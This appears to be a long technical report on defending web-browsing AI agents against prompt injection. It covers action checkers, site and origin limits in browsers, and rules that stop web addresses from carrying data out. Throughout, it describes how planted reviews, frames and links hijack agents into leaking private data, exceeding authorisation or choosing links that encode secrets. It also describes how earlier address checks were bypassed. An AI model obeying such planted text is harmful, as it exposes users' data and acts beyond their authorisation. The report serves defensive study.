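Misses and false blocks both fell, which is unusual because making a checker stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reduce both. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 authorised actions from prompt injection tests.

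The checkers are also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions with the original requests.

Some errors remained even when the rules were clear. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A checker that weighs authorisation against risk in this way will let an agent exceed its authorisation as long as the damage looks limited.

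The clearer requests helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. All three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated and proposed no out-of-scope actions. This doesn't show that a hijacked agent would respect the scope, because these tasks contained no attacks. The added rules were also complete and correct, because the researchers had derived them from the benchmark's answers.

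### Learning an agent's normal behaviour

A checker can get some information about where an argument came from without reading the web page. In *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), ordinary software compares each argument with the user's request and the earlier tool results, and records only the source of the match. For a payment, it might record that the amount came from the user and the account number from a file.

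Agent-Sentry first collects records of the agent's runs, both normal and under attack. It reduces each record to a pattern consisting of the tools the agent used to gather information before each action, the order of the actions, and the sources of their arguments. A request to read an invoice, check the balance and pay would produce the same pattern however the user worded it. Forwarding an email and then deleting it would produce a rarer pattern, which might mean that an attacker is removing evidence.

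When the agent proposes an action that would change something, Agent-Sentry looks up the run's pattern so far. It allows the action if it has seen that pattern only in normal runs and blocks it if it has seen the pattern only in attacks. If the pattern has occurred in both or in neither, a language model decides whether the action fits the user's request. This model reads the request, the earlier tool calls and the proposed action, but no retrieved content.

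Sequeira and colleagues extended AgentDojo to build a set of 1,455 normal and 5,278 attacked runs. They tested the intent check alone and then the full system.

| Environment | Attacks that pass, intent check alone | Attacks that pass, full system | Normal runs allowed, intent check alone | Normal runs allowed, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 27.0% | 13.2% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| Slack | 28.2% | 18.6% | 89.8% | 92.5% |
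| Travel | 8.0% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Workspace | 12.8% | 3.8% | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| Average | 19.0% | 9.5% | 91.0% | 94.6% |

The intent check alone let through nearly a fifth of attacks, even though none of the planted text could reach it. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that such a check works better as a supporting measure than as the main defence.

The full system's results overstate how well it would handle new tasks, because it had learned from every run it was tested on. When it learned from only half of the runs, it allowed 79.6% of normal runs. That test still included the half it had learned from, so it probably allowed only about two thirds of the normal runs it hadn't seen. A bank's assistant may do the same few things every day, but an agent that browses the open web will often need to do something new.

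The system also became slightly less secure as it learned from more runs, and the share of attacks that passed rose from 7.5% to 9.5%. Some patterns it had seen only in attacks turned out to occur in normal work too, so it stopped blocking them automatically and left them to the less reliable intent check.

In a separate test on AgentDojo itself, Agent-Sentry reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 3.7%, while utility fell only from 77.3% to 76.3%. CaMeL, the defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance, stopped every attack but left utility at 37.1%. Agent-Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned partly from AgentDojo runs.

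### Judging a command by its purpose

The same command can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. In *IntentGuard*, Cong, Qiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to free up disk space and first backs up some temporary files. A fixed rule about file permissions would block the backup, but their checker allows it because it serves the clean-up. They presented the system, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's IntentGuard, at a 2026 workshop of the AI research association AAAI.

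The workshop system keeps the user's request word for word and checks the agent's work against it at two gates. Before the agent starts, the Plan Gate checks the whole plan for obviously malicious aims and for steps that depart from the request. The Tool Gate then checks the tool in each step, along with the last few tool calls as a group. If either gate finds a fixable problem, the agent rewrites its plan, up to twice by default.

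Cong and colleagues tested this check with GPT-4o on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated tasks in ten fields. Averaged over five types of attack, the attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 6.2%. The agent completed 58.3% of its tasks under attack, up from 17.3% without a defence. When there were no attacks, the share of tasks it completed fell from 79.0% to 75.8%. Each task needed about three times as many model requests and took 46% longer. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, reduced the attack success rate almost as much, to 8.6%, but the agent then completed only 41.6% of its tasks under attack.

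These results are weak evidence about attacks planted in web pages, because the tested attacks were attached to the user's own prompt. The Plan Gate could catch them before the agent did anything, and it provided most of the protection. For one type of attack, 33% succeeded with only the Tool Gate on, compared with 8% with only the Plan Gate on. A web agent would normally make its first plan before reading the planted text, so it would depend more on the weaker Tool Gate. However, the user's request would contain no injected text, which should make any departure from it easier to recognise.

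### Harm spread over several steps

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining reasonable actions. Cong and colleagues give the example of a tool that collects email addresses and another that sends bulk email. Each has legitimate uses, but together they can send spam. The hotel agent likewise needs to read the calendar and fill in booking forms, but a form could disclose more of the calendar than the hotel needs. A checker that reads only metadata may not receive the form's contents.

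The workshop system reviews the last five tool calls together to catch harmful combinations. When Cong and colleagues removed this check, the attack success rate rose from 4.8% to 7.5%. A combination spread over more than five calls would not fit within that window. A longer window would help, but the checker would then have to find a connection between two calls among dozens of unrelated ones.

Auto mode's classifier also receives the earlier tool calls, apart from simple lookups, so it can take a sequence into account. But it has to approve or block one action at a time, so if the harm becomes apparent only at the tenth step, the first nine have already happened. Blocking the tenth step prevents harm that depends on it, such as a final payment, but can't undo earlier steps that each disclosed a small piece of private information. Parker's claim for the Critic has a similar limit, as it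 covers hijacked goals and data theft "within the action step".

### Attacks that stay within the task

An intent check compares each action with the user's request, so it cannot detect an attack whose goal fits that request. If the planted review steers the agent to a bad hotel under the price limit, every call still matches what the user asked for. Sequeira and colleagues say this is why their intent check fails on its own, and they also expect carefully designed attacks to imitate normal patterns of tool use.

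Agent-Sentry evaluates only tool calls that change something, so it might have no action to check if the user asked only for a recommendation. The agent would read the pages and write an answer, and the attacker would still have influenced the user's choice.

If the checker reads the reviews, it might detect that the comparison was unfair, but the planted review could deceive it too. Withholding the reviews prevents this but leaves the checker unable to tell whether the agent chose well. Ordinary software can avoid the problem for part of the comparison by ranking the hotels by price or by a rating from a source the attacker can't edit, but judging whether a hotel is quiet or pleasant usually requires other guests' reviews.

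## Choosing which sites the agent may read and act on

Site limits are simpler to enforce than an action checker, which relies on a model to judge each tool call. If the hotel agent may use only a few sites, ordinary software can block all others, however persuasive a planted review is. The hard part is choosing the sites and deciding what the agent may do on each one.

### How domain lists match addresses

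Some browsing tools let developers restrict the agent with a list of domains. Anthropic's web fetch tool, for example, accepts an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both in the same request. An entry can include a path, so "example.com/blog" covers only one part of a site. Allowlists protect better than blocklists against hostile sites, because an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any blocklist.

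In this tool, an entry for "example.com" also covers subdomains such as "docs.example.com". This is convenient if a hotel takes bookings on a subdomain of its own site. It is risky with hosting services that give each customer a subdomain, because an entry for the whole service also allows any page that an attacker hosts there. For these services, the developer should list only the subdomain the agent needs.

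An attacker can also register a domain that looks like Amazon's by replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same. Software treats the two as different domains, so an allowlist containing the real one should refuse the fake. But a blocklist entry for one doesn't cover the other, and a person who reviews a list or approves a new site may not notice the difference. Programs can also convert such characters differently, so the filter might check one site while the software that fetches the page opens another. Anthropic recommends using plain ASCII names where possible and testing the filter with look-alikes.

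A listed site can also redirect the agent elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites support redirects. If the software checks only the first address, the agent can start on a trusted site and end up on an attacker's, so the software has to check every address in the chain before it requests the page. Redirects are one reason OpenAI doesn't rely on lists of trusted sites and instead checks whether the exact address was already public.

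### Hostile content on a listed site

A domain list controls which sites the agent visits, but a single site may contain text from many people. The planted hotel review is on the hotel's own site, which has to be on the list. Chrome for Developers warns that otherwise trustworthy sites can pass on malicious instructions in third-party data, such as user comments.

Adverts and embedded frames can also add text from other authors to a page. A frame, or iframe, is an area of a web page that displays another page, often from another company, such as an advert, map or payment form. If the software checks only the addresses that the agent opens, a frame can bring in text from a site that isn't on the list. When Google tests Chrome's agent, it gives priority to attacks through adverts and social media posts, which Parker describes as having a broad reach.

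On some trusted domains, an attacker can write a whole page, for example by creating a Google Form. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such pages with ones where the attacker controls only a post or comment. In the tests, an agent handled private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then visited a second site containing an injection. The sites were mostly synthetic copies, so no real data leaked.

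When GPT-5.4 powered the agent built into BrowserOS, an open-source browser, hand-written injections succeeded in 98% of runs on the forms and 20% on Reddit pages, averaged over ten types of private information. When another model optimised the injections, the Reddit figure rose to 54%. An allowlist that included both domains would have stopped none of these attacks.

### The same-origin policy and how agents get around it

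Browsers have long kept websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. The http and https versions of a site are different origins, and so are "example.com" and "www.example.com". The policy stops a script on one origin from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious site open in one tab therefore can't read the user's bank page in another tab or in a frame on its own page.

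The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can copy a booking number from an email into a hotel's website. An agent is software, but it can move information in the same way, by reading a page from one origin, keeping the text in its input, and later typing it into a page from another. The policy doesn't apply because no script crosses between origins. An instruction planted in a page can therefore get the agent to do what the policy forbids a script on that page to do.

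The agent can act across origins as well as move data between them. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks for a summary of a status page. A note planted on that page presents an access request on another origin as an unfinished step. If the agent approves the request, it grants access that the user never mentioned.

Information can also cross origins without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a page with private information in a frame on another site, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private information from the frame into the outer page in every run, with all three models. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no frame and no injection. The request was ambiguous, since "the whole page" could include the frame, but a user might not realise that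 the frame belonged to another site.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security company demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent, but didn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

### Seven agentic browsers compared

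*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compares how seven products handle this boundary. The two University of Washington researchers built test sites on separate domains in January and February 2026 and asked each agent what it could read and do there. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
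|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The designs follow no common standard. Edge's agent freely read tabs from other origins but did not seem to detect frames within a page. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside frames from other origins.

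The tests don't always show whether an agent was unable to read a frame or its model declined to. The difference matters because a more persuasive injection might change the model's decision but can't give the agent an ability it lacks. Without Agent Mode, Atlas sometimes included framed text in early tests but not in the final ones, which suggests that its restriction may come from the model.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, first by a page from a frame belonging to another origin, and then by a frame from the page around it. The second is the greater concern, because modern browsers and websites usually keep private information out of frames on other companies' sites, while a page with private information may well display an advert in a frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the abilities this attack needs, but the researchers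 tried only simple injections on them, and none worked.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication and described the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla hadn't replied when the paper appeared.

Wang and colleagues' results largely answer OpenAI's objection. In their tests, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked private information to another origin in about two thirds of 150 runs with hand-written injections. Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 60% of its runs. The agents visited the two sites in turn instead of reading a frame, so blocking frames wouldn't have prevented these leaks.

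In a University of Washington news article, Kohlbrenner compared such attacks to the tricks people use on each other, but tailored for machines. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner urge particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run code in web pages.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker's account of Chrome's security, published in December 2025, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which applies origin limits to the agent. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins from those the planning model proposes. The function receives no untrusted web content, so instructions planted in a review can't reach it directly.

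The full design has two sets of origins, read-only and read-writable. The agent can read pages from both, but can click and type only on pages from read-writable origins. Chrome doesn't send the model any content from other origins. If a page on an approved origin displays an advert from an unrelated one, the user sees the advert but the model doesn't.

When the agent asks to visit a new origin during a task, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's action checker, decides whether the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it and starts loading the page. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin, which should catch many redirects away from an approved site. The agent can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared with it. Chrome classifies calls to tools outside the web, such as a calendar service, as reads or writes and checks that they suit the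 task.

Under this design, even a hijacked agent can send information only to the writable origins. This protection depends on the gating function, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google hasn't made clear how the function judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The function never reads the web page, but a planning model that has read it can still propose a site the attacker chose.

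### What Chrome has released since December 2025

The first version simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. Google launched auto browse, the feature that lets Chrome's agent act on websites, in January 2026. In the University of Washington tests, which took place around the same time, Chrome's agent could still read frames from other origins.

The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, gives more detail. In a copy archived in June 2026, the browser makes these checks when the agent is about to move to another page:

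1. It applies any rules set by the user's employer, then Google's lists of allowed and blocked destinations.
2. If no list covers the destination, it allows moves within the same origin.
3. For other destinations, it checks whether the site is sensitive and, if so, asks the user.
4. It allows any other origin that the agent already has permission to visit.
5. It treats the remaining origins as new.

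For a new origin, the browser can query Google's server, prompt the user or let the agent continue. Chromium's default in that copy is to let it continue. Google can change the setting remotely, so the default doesn't show what people's copies of Chrome do. The code also has a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser queries the server but only records the answer. This would let Google count the visits the check would refuse before blocking any.

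These checks apply to the main page but not to frames inside it. A separate setting can hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but it is part of a screenshot feature that is off by default.

The read-only set may still be missing. A Chromium file archived in August 2026 has a function for adding writable origins but no equivalent for read-only ones, and Chromium's record of each task also includes a set of writable origins. Google could enforce a read-only set on its servers, where the public code wouldn't reveal it. But Berschadski, writing the same month, says only that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task and doesn't mention a separate read-only set.

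### The two sets for the hotel task

If the user's calendar and mailbox are websites, the sets for the hotel task might look like this:

| Origins | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's calendar | Read-only | The agent needs the dates but has no reason to change them |
| An independent review site | Read-only | The agent only has to read the reviews |
| The three hotels' sites and their booking services | Read-writable | The agent has to enter dates to get prices |
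| The chosen hotel's payment service | Read-writable, added after the comparison | The agent needs it only for the booking |
| The mailbox, adverts and all other origins | None | The task doesn't need them |

The hotels' sites have to be writable from the start, even while the agent is only comparing them. The read-only set therefore protects the calendar and the review site, but not the hotels' sites, where the agent will read most of the planted text.

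The next table compares the full design with the first version. It assumes that the gating function works correctly unless stated otherwise, and that the first version lets the agent write on any origin it can visit.

| Attack | Full design | First version |
|---|---|---|
| A review tells the agent to search the user's mailbox | Stopped | Stopped |
| An advert in a frame contains instructions | Stopped, because the model never receives them | Can reach the model |
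| A review tells the agent to change the calendar | Stopped | Can succeed |
| A review tells the agent to enter private calendar details in a form on the hotel's site | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| A page sends the agent to a fake payment service | Succeeds if the gating function approves the site | Succeeds if the gating function approves the site |
| A false review makes the agent choose a worse hotel | Can succeed | Can succeed |

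Both versions greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can reach. But neither prevents it from misusing the sites the task requires, and the planted review is on one of those.

The fake payment service raises the same problem as an agent's request for wider permissions, because the gating function must decide whether to allow an unfamiliar site without reading the hotel's page. If it accepts any site that sounds like a payment service, an attacker can get a fake one accepted by giving it a suitable name.

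Origin sets also don't necessarily cover what the agent remembers from earlier tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Chrome and Comet could draw on previous chats when answering questions about other sites. They warn that an agent could remember a false bank phone number from a phishing page and later give it to the user as the real one. The agent wouldn't have to revisit the phishing site, so limiting the new task's origins wouldn't prevent this.

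### Tracking where information came from

The calendar attack succeeds because Origin Sets limit where the agent can send information but don't check which information it sends. When the agent reads a page, Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels the information with the page's origin. If the agent processes that information, for example by summarising it, the result keeps the label. Before the agent writes anything to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to confirm if they differ.

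In the hotel task, SOPGuard would interrupt the agent when it tried to enter private calendar details in the hotel's form, but also when it entered the travel dates, because those come from the calendar too. With three hotels, the user might have to confirm the dates three times before the agent had compared any prices. The developer could avoid this by letting the user agree at the start to send the dates to all three hotels.

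With SOPGuard, the rate of forbidden transfers in BrowserOS fell to zero. The paper's definition of a violation excludes transfers that the user approves, so even a user who approved every request would have a rate of zero. The result therefore shows that the software reliably detected transfers between origins, but not that users would make good decisions about them.

SOPGuard also might not prevent harmful actions that move no information. For example, an agent's click to approve an access request on another site may contain no labelled information. Origin Sets could stop that attack by denying the agent access to the site, so the two defences complement each other.

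### Lost tasks and extra confirmations

SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in utility on their own benchmark and three others. These results are encouraging, but benchmarks can't measure how many confirmations a busy person would tolerate.

The closest measurement of the effect of site limits comes from ClawGuard, whose fixed lists reduced agents' utility on web tasks by about a fifth. A few approvals per task recovered more than half of that loss. The lists covered more than websites, so site limits alone might lower utility less.

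A fixed list would be especially restrictive for tasks that involve finding new sites. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), a Google product director gives the example of comparing prices across airline and hotel websites. If the user hasn't named the hotels, nobody can list their sites before the agent searches for them.

Letting users approve new sites solves that problem but may weaken the protection. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can teach people to click through warnings without thinking. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users don't reliably notice or act on security warnings. Chrome's design therefore has a model approve most new origins and asks the user only about sensitive sites and actions. This interrupts users less, but the site limit then depends partly on another model's judgement.

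The unit of separation also affects how often the agent has to ask for approval. If approval covers one origin, the agent has to ask separately for a hotel's main site and its booking subdomain. If approval covers the whole site, the agent asks less often but can also visit any other subdomain, including one that an attacker controls. Chromium's code supports both options for new destinations and, by default, separates them by origin.

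Withholding frames can also block legitimate tasks. A hotel's booking calendar or payment form may be in a frame from another company, and if the gating function doesn't classify it as relevant, the agent can't complete the booking. Parker acknowledges that the right balance is hard to find before Google has seen how the limits affect users' tasks, and gives no figures for how many tasks they block.

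## Preventing web addresses from carrying private data out

An agent that may read a site but not type on it can still send data there, because each request includes the page's full address, and the part after the host name can contain almost any text. Suppose an attacker plants a review that tells the hotel agent to open a page on the attacker's server and include the user's travel dates in the address. If the agent complies, the attacker has the dates as soon as the request arrives, even if the server returns a blank page that the user never sees.

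OpenAI points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. Even if the agent doesn't open a page, its software may load an image for the answer or fetch a link to preview it, and the user probably won't notice.

Link previews in messaging apps can also leak private data. According to the security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with Shi and colleagues' content screen, apps such as Slack and Telegram can automatically request a link's address to show a preview. If a hijacked agent posts a link containing private data in a chat, that request sends the data out without anyone clicking the link. Limiting the agent's own browsing tool wouldn't prevent this, because the app makes the request.

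### Leaks behind a normal answer

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and automatically previewed web addresses. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the model's input also contained private data invented for the test. The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, description, main text or link text, telling the agent to send out the data either in one request or in fragments across four separate requests. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

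The agent contacted the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). Adding up the per-combination results gives 238 of the 240 single-request runs and 185 of the 240 runs with fragments. The agent did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs on harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer to the user looked harmless, so a check of the agent's answers alone would have missed nearly all of them.

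These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. The private data was directly in the model's input, and the system prompt explained little beyond how to call tools. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. In Anthropic's browser tests, however, attack success rates fell from one model to the next, so 88% is a poor guide to current commercial agents. The finding about harmless-looking answers is more likely to apply to them because it depends less on how easily the model is manipulated.

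The researchers also found private data in the agent's first request 96.7% of the time when the agent sent everything at once and 26.3% of the time when it sent fragments. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting the data helps it get past filters that examine one request at a time. That is plausible, but the rates reported for fragments are inconsistent. The rate for the first three requests is only 15.8%, although by the paper's definition it must be at least as high as the rate for the first request. The measuring software may have failed to recognise some of the fragments.

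Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the version with instructions in the main text, using 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
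| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gave the clearest result. The model tried to send data out in every run, and the allowlist, enforced by ordinary code, blocked every attempt. This was an easy case, though, because the attacker's domain was obviously not on the list.

The other zeros are weaker evidence. The filter for suspicious addresses, which the paper calls "redirect detection", doesn't follow redirects. It blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and a few words such as "collect", which also appears in the paper's example of an attack address. An attacker could use another word. With the last two filters on, the model made far fewer attempts, which is odd, because a filter that acts after the model has written a tool call shouldn't affect whether the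 model writes it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values under monitoring, but they don't explain how it would know it was being monitored.

The experiment still supports their main conclusion, that a control on the network is more reliable than a warning in the prompt. It does not show which addresses the control should permit when the agent has to browse widely.

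### Two rules on where an address came from

A domain list depends on who runs a site. OpenAI and Anthropic instead look at where the exact address came from.

OpenAI has a crawler that records addresses on the public web and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent loads the page. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user and waits for a decision. A hotel's public page about its rooms will probably pass, but an address with the user's travel dates attached probably won't, because nobody has published it.

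The reasoning is that an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI claims only that this feature, known as Safe Url, prevents the agent from "quietly" leaking user-specific data through the address itself. The user can still open an unverified link after the warning, so data may still leak, but not silently. OpenAI does not promise that the page is truthful or free of planted instructions.

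OpenAI's paper on the feature, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, also acknowledges a remaining leak. In the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger explains that an agent can still reveal data by choosing between addresses that are already public. He adds that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of that chat.

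Anthropic's rule checks addresses against the conversation instead of an index. At launch, Anthropic's web fetch tool, described in *Claude API* (Willison, September 2025), barred Claude from composing addresses. Anthropic documented the rule in more detail in early 2026. The tool accepts an address only if it has appeared in a user's message, in the output of a tool that the developer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch result. It also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data one address could carry if the main check failed.

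Each rule blocks some legitimate browsing. A hotel's results page for particular dates often has an address that no crawler has seen, so OpenAI's rule would interrupt the agent. Anthropic's rule would allow that page if the agent had found a link to it, but not if it had made the address by changing the dates in another one. Anthropic's rule is also much easier for other developers to copy, since it needs only a record of the conversation, not an index of the web. Its disadvantage is that the conversation may include links an attacker has just written.

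Earlier checks on addresses failed several times. Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, and Microsoft responded that May by generally blocking its chatbot from loading images. OpenAI added its first check in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrated another bypass, which exposed past chats and stored memories.

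A later restriction in ChatGPT still let the agent open addresses that differed by a single added letter, so data could leave one letter at a time. According to the report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the address was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat.

Rehberger expects adoption to remain a problem, since a developer at OpenAI may build a new feature without knowing about the check. Any image loader or preview tool that makes its own requests needs the same check as the main browser.

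### How much a choice of address reveals

Both rules are meant to stop the agent from writing private data into an address, but the agent can still choose which permitted address to request. If an attacker has two public pages, and the agent's choice between them depends on whether the user will be away next week, the attacker can learn the answer from the server's log even though neither address contains anything private.

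The size of this leak is easy to calculate. A choice between two equally likely options reveals one bit, the answer to one yes/no question. A choice between N options reveals at most log₂ N bits. If the agent makes k fetches and can choose any of the N addresses each time, there are Nᵏ possible sequences. The maximum leak is therefore

log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N bits.

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each fetch reveals up to 5.17 bits. Five fetches reveal up to 25.8 bits, enough to pick out one of about 60 million possibilities. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, and that an attacker could use thousands.

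N includes only the addresses whose traffic the attacker can observe. OpenAI's index presumably contains an enormous number of addresses, but the attacker learns nothing from a visit to a newspaper's site without seeing that site's logs. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because the agent may ignore the planted instructions or make mistakes while following them, and some choices may be more likely than others.

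The table shows how many fetches an attacker would need for different kinds of data, if the agent followed the instructions perfectly.

| Data | Bits | Fetches with 36 addresses | Fetches with 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes/no question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrival date within the next year | 8.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Random 128-bit access key | 128 | 25 | 13 |

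An agent that composed its own addresses could leak far more than this. Within Anthropic's 250-character limit, a single composed address could contain any item in the table. The two rules therefore greatly reduce how much an attacker can steal per request, but short secrets remain at risk.

### Links inside fetched pages

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Anthropic's rule allowed a much larger leak than intended (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). Claude's chat app could access memories of the user's past conversations. Its fetch tool could not open an address that Claude had composed, but it could open links in pages it had already fetched.

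Whoever controls a page also controls its links. Each page of Paul's test site had a set of links, and planted text gave Claude a pretext for choosing between them based on the user's personal details. Every link led to a page with more links, so Claude could reveal a little more with each choice without composing an address. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. It showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person who checked the page in a browser would not have seen it.

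אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog, calculates how much data this leak can carry. Each page had 27 links, so each choice revealed up to log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, for a total of about 143 bits over roughly 30 fetches. According to the post, the user had never told Claude the name of the city, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. Deleting obviously sensitive facts from an agent's memory therefore may not be enough, because the agent can deduce them from what remains.

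The rule had assumed that an address is safe if the agent didn't write it. In Paul's test, the agent's choice of address depended on the user's data, even though the addresses themselves didn't. The attacker could also supply new links at every step, so the agent never ran out of addresses or had to visit one twice. OpenAI's index would have made this harder, because it wouldn't contain pages that a server generates during the attack. The attacker would have needed to get suitable pages indexed beforehand.

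Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the fetch tool from following links that appear only in pages it has fetched. The company said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. The fix removes the attacker's unlimited supply of addresses, but it also prevents some ordinary browsing. If a hotel's front page links to its cancellation policy, Claude can no longer follow that link unless the policy page also appears in a search result or the user supplies its address.

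### What Anthropic's tools accept now

Anthropic changed the Claude app but did not make the same change the default for developers. Its *web fetch tool* documentation from early 2026 listed earlier fetch results as an accepted source of addresses. It also warned of a "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive. A copy from August 2026, after Paul's finding, has the same rule and warning.

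In October, Anthropic tightened the rule for Managed Agents, its service for running developers' agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, these agents can now fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the session, though links in pages they fetched earlier still count. Later that month, Anthropic also let administrators turn off web fetching for their whole organisation.

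Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the fetch tool's documentation, describes the rules in November 2026. Developers who call Claude through Anthropic's API can now turn off each source of addresses separately. All of the sources are on by default.

| Where the address has appeared | Claude app since July 2026 | Managed Agents since October 2026 | API default in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
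| User's message | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Search results | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Links in pages fetched earlier | Refused | Accepted | Accepted, but the developer can turn this off |
| Only in Claude's own output | Refused | Refused | Refused |

A developer who wants the app's protection can exclude fetched pages as a source and still accept search results. This is probably the right setting for an agent with access to private data, unless its task depends on following links.

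Output from the developer's own tools needs similar care. If the hotel agent reads email through such a tool, every link in those emails counts as an accepted address by default. An attacker can therefore get an address accepted by sending an email that the agent reads, without the agent first fetching a page.

Some tools also repeat text that Claude gave them, for example in an error message. An address that Claude composed can then appear in the tool's output and pass the check, which assumes that tool output comes from somewhere other than the model. Anthropic's documentation warns of this and recommends excluding any tool that runs code written by Claude. Managed Agents are stricter, as the check ignores output from their command-line, file-reading and MCP tools.

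Every version of the rule allows links from user messages, but these can be a problem too. A user who pastes a long email into the chat makes all its links acceptable without having chosen any of them. The fetch tool can't distinguish a link the user wants opened from one that happened to be in the pasted text.

The fetch tool now also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the credential appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. This should stop some serious leaks if an address gets past the main rule. The check won't catch names, travel dates or medical conditions, which don't look like credentials. It also doesn't affect the leak in Paul's test, where no address contained the data.

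### Caps, caching and bans on repeat visits

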